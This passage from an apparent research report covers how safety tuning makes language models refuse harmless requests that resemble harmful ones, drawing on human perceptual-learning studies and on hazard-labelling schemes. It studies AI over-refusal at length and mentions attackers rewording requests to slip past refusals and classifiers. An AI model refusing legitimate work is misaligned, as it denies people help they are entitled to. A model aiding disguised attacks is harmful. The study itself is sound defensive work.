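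| What separated the categories | Test score, easy first | Test score, hard throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a tone | 67.8% | 66.1% |
| Height of a demon's horns, with a small difference | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| Height of a demon's horns, with a larger difference | 97.8% | 67.1% |
| Height of a demon's horns, with a small difference, and a hint halfway through | 69.5% | 75.1% |
| Colour saturation of a demon | 60.9% | 51.0% |

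Starting with easy examples made no significant difference for the tones, where the learners knew what to listen for. It made a large difference when they had to discover that the horns mattered while eye size, lightness and the presence of a nose varied at random. Telling both groups that horn height was the key improved both at once and removed the benefit of starting with easy examples. Easy examples had evidently been helping people find the right feature, and a one-sentence hint worked as well. The gain for colour, which is harder to put into words, was fragile, with accuracy falling from 68% to 57% during the test, once feedback had stopped.

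Pashler and Mozer describe Khan, Zhu and Mutlu's mathematical account of this result. Suppose a learner considers every rule of the form "this feature, above this cut-off", and discards each rule that an example contradicts. If the learner already knows which feature matters, the best lesson is two examples, one just above the cut-off and one just below it. If not, the teacher should start with examples far from the cut-off. A New World demon with very tall horns is consistent with almost any cut-off for horn height, so it eliminates few of the rules about horns. The other features vary randomly, which eliminates most of the rules about them. Once only rules about horns are left, examples near the cut-off become the most useful. The more features there are to consider, the more slowly the teacher should move towards hard examples.

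Studies using medical images give some support for training people on easy examples. Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, taught one group to classify mammograms using only clear-cut cases and another using a representative range. The group trained on clear-cut cases was more accurate on a test that included various kinds of case, although it struggled with images very unlike those it had seen. Hornsby and Love suggest that people judge a new case by recalling a few old ones, and that memories of ambiguous cases add noise. Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, reported that moving from easy to hard examples helped people learn to recognise melanoma.

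These results are evidence against using hard examples, but less clear evidence against using near-miss pairs. The two members of a near-miss pair lie close to the boundary and match in everything except the feature that matters. Pashler and Mozer's hard demons were close to the boundary but not matched. Two demons whose horns differed by eight pixels might also differ in eyes, lightness and nose, so the learner had four possible explanations for the label. In a matched pair, only the horns would differ, which should give the learner some of the help that easy examples gave in these experiments.

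Starting with easy examples may do more than show learners which feature matters. In a follow-up to the colour experiment, Pashler and Mozer kept hue and brightness constant for each learner, so that only saturation varied. People who trained on subtle differences still learned almost nothing, and starting with easy examples still helped, though apparently by less. Removing distractions does not make a difference visible if it is too small for the learner to notice.

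The best training schedule depends on what the learner already knows. Near misses make sense from the start if the learner knows the relevant feature and can perceive it, because the learner then only has to find where the boundary lies. If there are many candidate features and the difference is subtle, the evidence favours starting with examples that differ greatly and introducing near misses later. Training only on clear cases suits a learner with a poor memory for examples, provided that unusual cases are rare or someone else handles them.

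Easy pairs of requests need to be chosen with care, because some can be told apart without considering harm. A question about building a bomb and one about baking a cake differ in topic, so a learner can get every pair like this right without learning anything about harm. Pashler and Mozer mention a teaching method with the same weakness, in which the teacher prints two unfamiliar letters in red and green and gradually removes the colour. In a careful study with pigeons, this kind of method worked less well than plain trial and error. In the demon experiments, by contrast, the easy examples exaggerated the feature that mattered and varied the others at random. The equivalent for refusals is a pair of requests about killing a neighbour and killing a frozen program, which share a verb but differ obviously in what would be harmed.

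### When practice makes judgement trustworthy

Years of practice do not guarantee skill. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, known for documenting errors of judgement, and Klein, known for studying the intuitions of firefighters and other professionals, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain valid cues, meaning signs reliably linked to the outcome, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

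People's descriptions of themselves as experts can be a poor guide to their skill. In *Perceptual expertise improves category detection in natural scenes*, Reeder, Stein and Peelen (2015) asked 34 self-described car experts whether pairs of photographs showed the same model of car. The d' scores ranged from −0.34, slightly worse than guessing, to 4.74, which is nearly perfect. Those with higher scores were also better at spotting cars in street scenes (a correlation of 0.58) but not significantly better at spotting people.

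Chick sexers meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The bead is a valid cue, and experts checked the birds that trainees had sorted. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they could cut it open to check. But Biederman and Shiffrar mention that sexers also handled doubtful birds by calling them male. Egg producers had no use for males, so nobody was likely to discover the mistake.

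Refusing when in doubt hides a chat model's errors in much the same way. The user may have been a nurse or a poisoner, but after a refusal the conversation rarely shows which. People who are wrongly refused seldom report it, and they can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. Harmful requests that the model answers are also hard to spot, because any harm happens later, in another place, and often to someone who doesn't know about the conversation.

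User ratings don't fill the gap. A biologist who is wrongly refused will give a low rating, but so will a would-be poisoner who is rightly refused, and the poisoner will give a high rating if the model answers. Training on these ratings alone would reward answering in all these cases. That would raise the model's threshold for refusing, but there is little reason to expect it to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

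Whether a model has valid cues for deciding to refuse depends on the request. The wording is enough to tell blowing up a balloon from blowing up a house, but it may not be enough for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends. If a tenth of harmful requests were worded exactly like benign ones, a model that saw only the text would have to either answer those harmful requests or refuse the identical benign ones, however long it trained. It could separate them only with more information, such as who is asking or what they asked before.

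Radiologists also get poor feedback, since they may learn only years later, or never, that they missed a tumour. They can practise on old cases with known outcomes. Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) used such a training set, with immediate feedback, in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*. An earlier study had found that radiologists from one Asian population detected only 48% of cancers and that most of the lesions they missed were star-shaped.

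Developers can do something similar with labelled requests, but they have no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm which requests are hazardous. The liver study also lacked an objective measure of fat, so Marris and colleagues used the average grade from five experts as the correct answer. They excluded 119 of the 505 livers because at least one expert was more than a grade away from that average. Their novices could learn at best to agree with the experts, and only on cases where the experts roughly agreed with one another. Similarly, a model trained on labelled requests can learn at best to agree with the people who labelled them.

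### From human learners to models

For someone training human reviewers to judge requests, the experiments suggest a fairly definite procedure:

- **Contrast.** Mix hazards with benign requests that share their topic and wording, so that little except the harm separates them.
- **Order.** Start with pairs in which that difference is large, and make it smaller as the learner improves. Use near misses straight away for a distinction the learner already understands.
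- **Explanation.** Name the diagnostic feature if there is one. If its meaning depends on context, show many varied cases, including rare ones.
- **Feedback.** Give the correct answer promptly after each judgement, and have the learner judge single requests, as they will in the job.

Developers can use the procedure only as a source of hypotheses for training a language model. A language model learns by gradient descent, in which the training program compares the model's output with the desired one and slightly adjusts millions or billions of weights to reduce the error. The feedback is immediate, and developers commonly shuffle the examples, so a model already gets much of the benefit that Kornell and Bjork's students got from mixing.

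The findings about order of difficulty are the least certain to apply to AI models. Hornsby and Love attribute the advantage of clear cases to the limits of human memory, which a model doesn't share in the same form. Pashler and Mozer point out that many machine classifiers learn most from examples close to the boundary between categories, because those examples do the most to determine where it lies. A support vector machine's boundary, for instance, depends only on the examples nearest to it. But such classifiers usually start with a fixed list of features. A language model has to learn which of a very large number of features matter, which is the situation in which easy examples helped people.

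Explanations may also work differently for models than for people. People who read that horn height was the key to the distinction improved immediately, but a training example that consists of a request and a refusal doesn't explain the refusal. A developer can add reasons to the examples or put the rule in the system prompt, though the model may still not apply the rule as a person would.

Another difference is that the novices could not at first see what mattered about a chick, while a language model may already represent the difference between two requests but fail to use it, as Cao and colleagues' weakened models did. More practice at recognition might not help such a model much. Training can also have side effects that these human experiments did not test for, such as the threshold shifts that Dong and colleagues found on unrelated benchmarks.

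Finally, people can reword a harmful request until it resembles a benign one, whereas chicks and livers do not adapt to the people who examine them. A feature that separates the two kinds of request well in training may therefore become less reliable once people learn to disguise it.

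## Why safety tuning teaches surface cues

The chick-sexing novices stopped relying on a surface cue once they read instructions describing a better one. Safety tuning rarely includes such instructions. The model sees harmful prompts paired with refusals, so it can learn to refuse because of anything those prompts have in common. Research from 2026 traces the resulting mistakes to the harmless wording in harmful prompts, the weights that similar prompts share, and the repetitive wording of refusals. These causes overlap, and all of them may affect the same model.

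### Harmless wording in harmful prompts

Most of the text in a harmful prompt is harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet at an office and steal sensitive documents. Offices, cabinets, documents and the phrase "the steps" all appear in harmless requests too. Training a model to refuse this prompt makes refusal more likely for the text as a whole, without identifying which words make the request harmful.

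Xue and colleagues call the harmless remainder of a harmful prompt a **refusal trigger**. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove only the harm, and checked that GPT-4o would answer the result. The filing-cabinet prompt became a question about how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". They also made three more versions of each trigger, each further from the original than the last. The furthest version of the filing-cabinet trigger was "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

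They then tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused anything, on the harmful prompts and refusals. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that it refused.

| Harmless prompt | Before tuning | Tuned with ordinary benign data added | Tuned on harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, the rest kept | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
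| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The ordinary benign data came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and carried four times the weight of the harmful data in training. It helped less than one might expect, probably because general instructions seldom mention locked cabinets or confidential documents. A model can therefore fit both sets of examples by refusing whatever resembles the harmful set. To prevent this, Xue and colleagues propose training on the triggers themselves, paired with answers.

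The fall from 71% to 45% as the wording moved away from the original supports their explanation, but shared wording can't account for all the refusals. In a related test, Llama 3 tuned with the same ordinary data refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, and a Qwen model refused 30%. Maths problems have almost nothing in common with a prompt about stealing documents, so the tuning must also have made the models more likely to refuse in general. The 71% figure is also close to a worst case, because each test prompt was the harmless counterpart of a prompt in the training data.

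Xue and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside a tuned Llama 2. The model's activations on ordinary user requests were closer to its activations on the triggers when it refused the request than when it answered. That fits the explanation, but this model also refused about 95% of the triggers, so the activations may have been similar only because the model was about to refuse in both cases.

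### Weights that similar prompts share

The second mechanism is that a model uses the same weights for every prompt. A change to those weights that makes it refuse one prompt also affects its replies to others, even if the prompts have no phrase in common.

A very simple model might add up one weight for each important word in a request and refuse if the total is high. Training it to refuse "kill a person" raises the weights for "kill" and "person" equally. "Kill a process" contains one of those two words, so its total rises by half as much, even though that phrase never appeared in training. A question about hurricanes contains neither word, so its total stays the same.

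*Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies this idea to real language models. If x is a prompt that the model learns to refuse and x′ is another prompt, then for a small training step:

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how far the replies to the two prompts depend on the same weights. The calculation starts with each prompt's gradient, a list of how much a small change in each weight would alter the model's scores for the possible first words of its reply. It covers only the first word because that word largely determines whether a refusal follows. Multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products gives their similarity. Dividing this by the similarity of x′ to itself puts the result on a common scale, on which the two "kill" requests in the simple model would score 0.5.

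The paper reports tuning three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. All three learned to refuse most toxic prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing a question about eliminating jobs at a company rose and fell with the probability of refusing one about "terminating" people the user dislikes. The probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% for part of the training.

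K between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts stayed high and nearly constant throughout tuning. Ordinary tuning therefore taught the model to refuse without making its responses to the two kinds of prompt depend on different weights, and it came to refuse both more often.

The measurement is rough because it used only 25 prompts of each kind and some of the models' weights. K was also higher between seemingly toxic and ordinary prompts than among ordinary prompts, so it must reflect more than apparent danger, perhaps the short question form of the test prompts. The better evidence is that safety tuning caused fewer false refusals when an extra training stage reduced K first.

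If refusals can spread between similar prompts, answers should too, so training on harmless look-alikes with good answers should reduce false refusals, though it may not eliminate them. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines why some may remain. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful prompts closely resembled one another, so their effects accumulated, while the gradients from harmless look-alikes pointed in many different directions. The harmful gradients were also more similar to the gradients that would make the model refuse a look-alike than to those that would make it answer. Training on correctly labelled look-alikes still reduced false refusals in most of the paper's tests.

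One likely reason the harmful gradients are so alike is that refusals are repetitive. A model in training can refuse a thousand requests with the same sentence, but it has to produce a different reply for each question it answers.

### Stock refusals

A typical refusal in safety-tuning data consists of a stock refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim argue that these parts teach different things. The statement is the same for every prompt, so a model can learn when to produce it from any feature that harmful prompts share, such as a violent verb. A rationale for refusing to explain counterfeiting has to address counterfeiting, so the model must make some use of what the prompt asks for.

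This was the difference between their two tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The training replies for the stricter copy opened with a refusal statement, while those for the other contained only the rationale. Kim and Kim tuned further copies to find out what it was about the statement that mattered:

| Form of each safety reply in training | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% |
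| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then reasons | 55% |
| Reasons, with a stock refusal at the end | 60% |
| Reasons only | 71% |

All five copies complied with 2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. The polite opening has nothing to do with refusing, yet it did almost as much damage as the stock refusal, so using a fixed opening seems to be a large part of the problem, whatever its wording. Length doesn't explain the results. When Kim and Kim cut each rationale to one sentence, about as long as a stock refusal, the resulting models still answered many more harmless questions than models trained on the stock refusal alone.

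In another experiment, Kim and Kim tested whether the refusal statement ties refusal to particular words. They chose five risky words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and tuned one model for each. In the training data for the "shoot" model, the refusal statement appeared only in replies to harmful prompts containing that word, about 51 of the 256. The rest of the replies contained only rationales. This model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as shooting a photograph or a goal, compared with 88% for a model trained without the refusal statement. The models for the other four words answered 88% to 90% of the same questions.

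The results for the other words are less clear. Compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 36% in the model for "money", but it also fell to 42% in each of the other four models, so most of the drop was unrelated to the word. For "kill", compliance fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three questions out of 50. The experiment gives good evidence that a model can learn to associate a stock refusal with a word, but not that this happens equally for every word.

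Kim and Kim also blanked out one word of a prompt at a time and measured how much the model's uncertainty about the first word of its response changed. In the model trained on rationales, the influential words were meaningful in 78 of the 79 harmless XSTest prompts they inspected. In the model trained on statements and rationales, the influential words were risky words in 48 prompts and uninformative ones in 24. This comparison somewhat favours the rationale model because a rationale usually opens by naming the subject, so its first word would depend on the prompt's content even if the decision to refuse did not.

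### Missing or unused

All three mechanisms explain how a model comes to refuse harmless prompts, but not what happens inside the model when it refuses one. The model may not represent the difference between that prompt and a harmful one, or it may represent the difference and refuse anyway.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that a model's activations often distinguish harmful requests from ones that only look harmful. They compared a chat model's activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's request with those slightly later, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. At the end of the request, the activations for harmless prompts that the model went on to refuse were closer to those for other harmless prompts. After the markers, they were closer to those for prompts that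 the model refused. The activations seemed to reflect harmfulness first and the decision to refuse afterwards.

In a further test, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model could answer only "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the model's activations in the direction associated with harmfulness changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them in the direction associated with refusal mostly left the answer at "No", as though the model would refuse the request without judging it harmful.

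A reader of the online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* questioned what "refusal" meant in this test, since answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The authors replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level by eliciting refusal words. That weakens the test, because "No" is a refusal word, and pushing the model towards such words would keep its answer at "No" whatever it represented about harm.

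*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, by contrast, concludes that methods which rely on internal features to separate toxic prompts from seemingly toxic ones are unreliable. It used k-means, an algorithm that needs no labels, to sort tuned models' activations for the XSTest prompts into two groups. Even at the best layer, the groups matched the division between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts less than 76% of the time.

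These findings conflict less than they seem to, because k-means finds the most prominent grouping, which need not be the one that matters for refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B grouped prompts mainly by task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. Harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused sat among the other prompts for the same task. K-means with two clusters could easily miss a smaller difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

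Two requests can also have high gradient similarity when the model's internal representations of them clearly differ. In the simple model that adds up word weights, "kill a person" and "kill a process" are easy to tell apart because each contains a word that the other lacks, but half the effect of training on one still carries over to the other.

The layer researchers examine may matter too. Chen and colleagues plotted activations from Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that harmful and wrongly refused prompts were separated at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. This would be consistent with the model encoding the difference and then losing some of it before producing a reply. However, the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so prompts that overlap in the plots may still be separate in the model.

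### How much the internal signal contains

Later work supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that there are two signals. *HARC* (2026) reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five model families. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 models on prompts that some refused and others answered. The signal after the markers varied with each model's decision. The signal at the end of the request was similar whether or not a model refused, as expected if it reflects the request rather than the decision.

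But the signal at the end of the request turned out to be weak. Mishra and colleagues reworded harmful and harmless prompts, then ranked them by harm using the detector that Zhao and colleagues had built on this signal. In all 15 models, a classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases ranked the prompts better. Improved detectors did about as well as classifiers that used a general-purpose numerical summary of the text. So even if the signal is independent of refusal, it may still depend largely on surface cues.

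Prompts on the same topic are the hardest test. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Schwarz in which the AUC of such detectors fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on matched harmful and benign prompts. The models may still have represented the distinction, because a detector can learn surface cues from its own training data just as a model can. Maskey and colleagues ran into this problem with a probe that separated correct refusals from false ones almost perfectly at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, which they attributed to differences in wording between the datasets.

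Most of the separation that probes find between harmful and benign prompts seems to exist before safety tuning. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), probes separated the two with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94 in three base models and 0.95 to 0.98 in their safety-tuned versions. If that separation reflects harm, the models had learned most of what they needed in pre-training, and tuning mainly had to connect it to refusal. But the separation may instead reflect topic, a surface cue that tuning could then have connected to refusal.

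### What this means for the remedy

According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), if a model's representation of harm is intact, developers should repair the step that turns it into a reply. If the representation is poor, they need more or better safety data. Developers can't tell from refusal rates which problem a model has. The models that Cao and colleagues weakened by further training seemed to need the repair rather than more data.

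The cause of a false refusal probably depends on how similar the harmless request is to a harmful one. When a model refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon, it very likely represents the difference between a balloon and a house, since it can discuss both. The refusal then more likely comes from what tuning has taught the model to associate with "blow up", and changing the wording of the training refusals may be enough to fix it. When two laboratory requests differ in one technical detail, there is much less reason to assume that the model represents the difference that matters. Training on near-miss pairs might teach it that difference, but rewording refusals would not.

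A developer can get some idea of which case applies by training a probe on near-miss pairs from some topics and testing it on pairs from others. If the probe works on the new topics, that suggests the model represents the distinction but doesn't use it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might still represent the distinction in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

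## Deciding which requests are real hazards

Near-miss pairs can teach a model only the distinction that their labels draw. Training can average out scattered labelling mistakes, because correct labels on similar requests outweigh one wrong label, but it can't correct a mistake that labellers make consistently. If they mark every question about toxins as a hazard, more examples will only strengthen the model's tendency to treat these questions as hazards.

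### What a labeller has to judge

Whether an answer would really help someone cause harm depends on how bad the harm would be, how much the answer adds to what anyone can already find, how specific it is, and who is likely to be asking.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) sorts 542 biology prompts into three sets, mainly by severity. The narrowest set covers knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as ways to get around the screening of DNA orders, and a model should refuse these prompts from general users. The second covers methods, such as virus engineering, that have notable potential for misuse but that verified researchers may need. The third contains ordinary biology and harmless questions about alarming subjects, and a model should always answer these prompts.

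Some labels go out of date because they depend on what an answer adds to what is already available. In its rules for cybersecurity requests, Anthropic treats finding a software vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and as low-risk if they could. As those models improve, the same request can move from high-risk to low-risk.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-level specificity scale for requests for a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a vulnerability is real. The scale measures how much work an attacker would still have to do after receiving the demonstration. At level 1, the demonstration only triggers the flaw, for instance by crashing the program. At level 4, it already gives unauthorised access, or would after a trivial change. A demonstration of a very serious vulnerability can therefore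 score low if it leaves most of the work undone.

Saebo and colleagues checked the scale by asking two AI models to build full attacks with and without a working demonstration. At level 4, the demonstration raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 and the other's from 21 to 26. The demonstration helped much more at level 3 than at level 2, which supports their choice to count levels 1 and 2 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky.

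A fixed rule would take less work than judging each request. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ mainly in the target protein. It assigns risk labels from official databases, so a request is "dual-use" if its target protein comes from a listed dangerous agent or is tagged as a toxin. Such labels are consistent, but they reflect the topic of the request rather than what the answer would enable.

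One of those dual-use requests is for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is a plausible step towards an antidote. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) classes a very similar task, designing peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, as routine because it resembles work on antivenom. A model that refused every request naming a toxin would appear to recognise hazards well under the first set of labels, but to refuse legitimate work under the second. Labelling by topic can therefore define a hazard by a surface cue, such as the mention of a toxin.

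### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic's rules for the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 are a worked example of a labelling scheme. They divide requests into four categories:

| Category | Why a request belongs there | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | It offers attackers far more than defenders | Debugging malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Security professionals do it daily, but it imitates an attack | Developing an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
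| Low-risk dual use | It tends towards defence | Finding a vulnerability that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | It has little or no potential for abuse | Reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

The first and last examples make a good near-miss pair. Both involve studying malicious code closely, but debugging makes the malware work, while reverse engineering shows a defender what it does.

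Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, such as evading detection software, but it prohibits them because it judges that attackers would gain much more. A prohibited request can therefore come from someone with a legitimate purpose. Whether a high-risk request is legitimate depends on who is doing the work and who authorised it, and the text might include neither.

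The scheme has no category for scams that don't involve malware, because Anthropic leaves fraud to other safeguards. A developer with several policies needs to label each request under every policy, since a request can be harmless under the cybersecurity rules but a hazard under another set.

### Different deployments, different labels

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may run on the same base model but need different boundaries within the same topic. In the policy it studies, a model should refuse to write targeted political manipulation but answer factual questions about the same election. The paper describes the boundary between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information as a normative choice for each deployment, with no objective ground truth.

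Ready-made labels may not match that choice. LlamaGuard-3, a widely used safety classifier, has a category for elections, but it covers only false information about electoral systems and processes, so it would miss the manipulation that López-Ávila and colleagues wanted to catch.

Whether a request is a hazard depends on who has access to the system as well as on the request's subject. Wintermute and colleagues argue that an open consumer assistant should not have to meet the same standard as a restricted platform for verified life scientists. The same request could then be a hazard on only one of them.

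Developers can avoid relabelling everything for each product by recording the facts about a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Saebo and colleagues did this with their four levels. Under their main cut-off, 157 of the 430 requests for a demonstration count as safe. Moving the cut-off down one level reduces that number to 99, and moving it up one level raises it to 237. Neither change requires the experts to review any requests again.

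### Who should label

Judging requests in specialist subjects takes experts, who are expensive and slow. Marshall and colleagues used 15 people with doctorates in fields such as virology and biosecurity, put every prompt through three rounds of review and kept only those that reached consensus. This should make the labels trustworthy, but it probably also removes many of the prompts on which experts would disagree, so a model may score better on such a set than on real requests. In the liver study, too, the novices never saw the images that had divided the experts.

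People without specialist training can agree well when most cases are clear. In *SalamahBench* (2026), two annotators judged whether 500 prompts from a general Arabic safety collection were harmful, and they agreed on 94.4% of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.82.

Agreement is lower on borderline cases. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, selected prompts to which a group of classifiers had given a probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Six university students labelled them as safe or harmful, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.55. The students' labels differed from the dataset's original ones on 27.5% of prompts, with some changing from safe to harmful and others from harmful to safe.

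Some of the new labels were not obviously better. One prompt labelled "Completely Harmful" was "What is an insult for someone with a hairy back?" The label may reflect the category for harmful language in the students' guidelines, but a policy against giving people real help to cause harm would hardly require a refusal. Unclear instructions are common in this kind of work. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of human-evaluation guidelines in language research that found flaws such as ambiguous definitions and unaddressed edge cases in 77% of them.

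Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. The three security specialists who applied Saebo and colleagues' scale averaged more than five years' experience. Any two of them chose the same level 52.5% of the time and fell on the same side of the main cut-off 82.4% of the time.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. Three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies to people with mental health problems. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40, and was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they held different clinical philosophies, with some judgements putting safety first, others keeping the person engaged, and others giving more weight to culture. Averaging their ratings could therefore produce a compromise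 that none of them would endorse.

However, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a reliability of about 0.77 among clinicians who also rated chatbot replies. The clinicians sorted replies into a few broad grades, from best practice to high potential for harm, which may have made agreement easier. Together, the two studies suggest that the rating task matters as much as the raters' qualifications, though neither is direct evidence about labelling requests.

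The second study also tested a judge model, a language model used as a labeller. Adding GPT-4o as another rater left reliability almost unchanged at 0.76. GPT-4o underrated serious risk in 4.5% of comparisons with a clinician and overrated it in 3.9%. Ferrao and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap when the task was to decide whether a description of a user's intent was badly wrong. Their judge model agreed with a domain expert on 74% of cases, compared with 80% for two humans.

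Judge models can also agree with one another and still be wrong. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) used five of them to decide whether prompts asked for working code or for knowledge. They were unanimous on all 320 prompts in a set of malware requests, but their agreement fell to a kappa of 0.775 on a set with many prompts near the boundary between the two. Even the unanimous labels could be wrong if all five models had learned the same surface cue.

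These results favour having experts write the rules and settle the hard cases, while trained annotators or a judge model label the rest, with regular checks against the experts. Anthropic took a related approach when it revised its biology classifier. It rewrote the rules, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them, and then used them to develop new training data.

### How label errors hide sensitivity

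Disagreement between labellers puts a limit on the highest d' that a test can measure. Suppose that each labeller gives the wrong answer with probability e, and that their mistakes are independent. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

The security specialists agreed on whether a request fell on the safe or risky side 82.4% of the time, which gives an error rate e of about 0.098. Suppose a perfect model is tested on a set of requests that one such specialist labelled, half of which are hazards. The model will appear to refuse only 90.2% of the hazards, because the other 9.8% are benign requests with the wrong label. It will also appear to refuse 9.8% of the benign requests. Its measured d' is z(0.902) − z(0.098), or about 2.6, although its true d' is infinite.

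Label errors also make real improvements look smaller. The table shows what the same test would measure for three models that make both kinds of error equally often. The last column uses the majority vote of three labellers, which cuts the label error rate to 2.7% if the labellers' mistakes are independent.

| True d' | Measured d', one labeller | Measured d', majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
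| 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Perfect | 2.6 | 3.9 |

With one labeller, a real improvement from 2.0 to 3.0 raises the measured score by little more than half a point. The highest score a model can get is even lower when hazards are rare. If only one request in ten were a hazard, about half of the requests labelled as hazards would be benign, and even a perfect model would score only about 2.3.

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured values of d' above 2.6 for several models. This is not a contradiction, because most of the requests in their test came from collections with fairly clear cases, where labellers make fewer mistakes.

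The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that labellers make errors independently. If they share a misconception, they agree on the wrong answer, so their disagreement understates the true error rate. Adding more labellers with the same misconception won't help. A majority vote among psychiatrists with different philosophies is also a problem, because it mostly shows which philosophy more of them hold.

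The benefit of better labels for training is less clear. When Ferrao and colleagues replaced the original labels with their students' labels and kept everything else the same, their classifier's average F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.) The gain was small even though more than a quarter of the labels changed. Label errors may have little effect on training, or the new labels may have had almost as many errors as the old ones. Errors in the test labels may also have hidden part of the gain.

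### When the text does not settle the question

Better labellers can't help if a request doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is a real hazard. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An attacker could send a request with the same wording as a vaccine researcher's, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

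A labeller should first check everything the model would receive. In one of Wintermute and colleagues' tasks, a user asks for help producing the protein described in an attached file. Nothing in the message is alarming, but the file contains the sequence of a toxin. A labeller who saw only the message would wrongly call the request benign.

If a fifth of hazards and a fifth of benign requests can't be told apart from each other, a model that judges all the others perfectly can refuse 80% of hazards and no benign requests, or every hazard and 20% of benign requests. Refusing some of the ambiguous requests at random would give results in between.

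Labellers can at least mark such requests as ambiguous instead of guessing. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) groups prompts on the same topic into sets of one benign, one malicious and one dual-use prompt. Four computer science students checked that each dual-use prompt had both plausible benign uses and plausible malicious ones. The developer still has to decide how the model should respond to dual-use prompts.

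One approach is to label each wording by the likely mix of people who send it. Suppose 998 of every 1,000 people who ask a certain question about growing a virus are students or researchers and two are attackers. Because they all get the same label, calling the question benign helps both attackers, while calling it a hazard turns away all 998 others. Calling it a hazard can still be right if the harm would be catastrophic. But nobody knows the true mix, and it differs between a school tutor and a laboratory tool. The label can also change the mix, because attackers will adopt whatever wording gets an answer.

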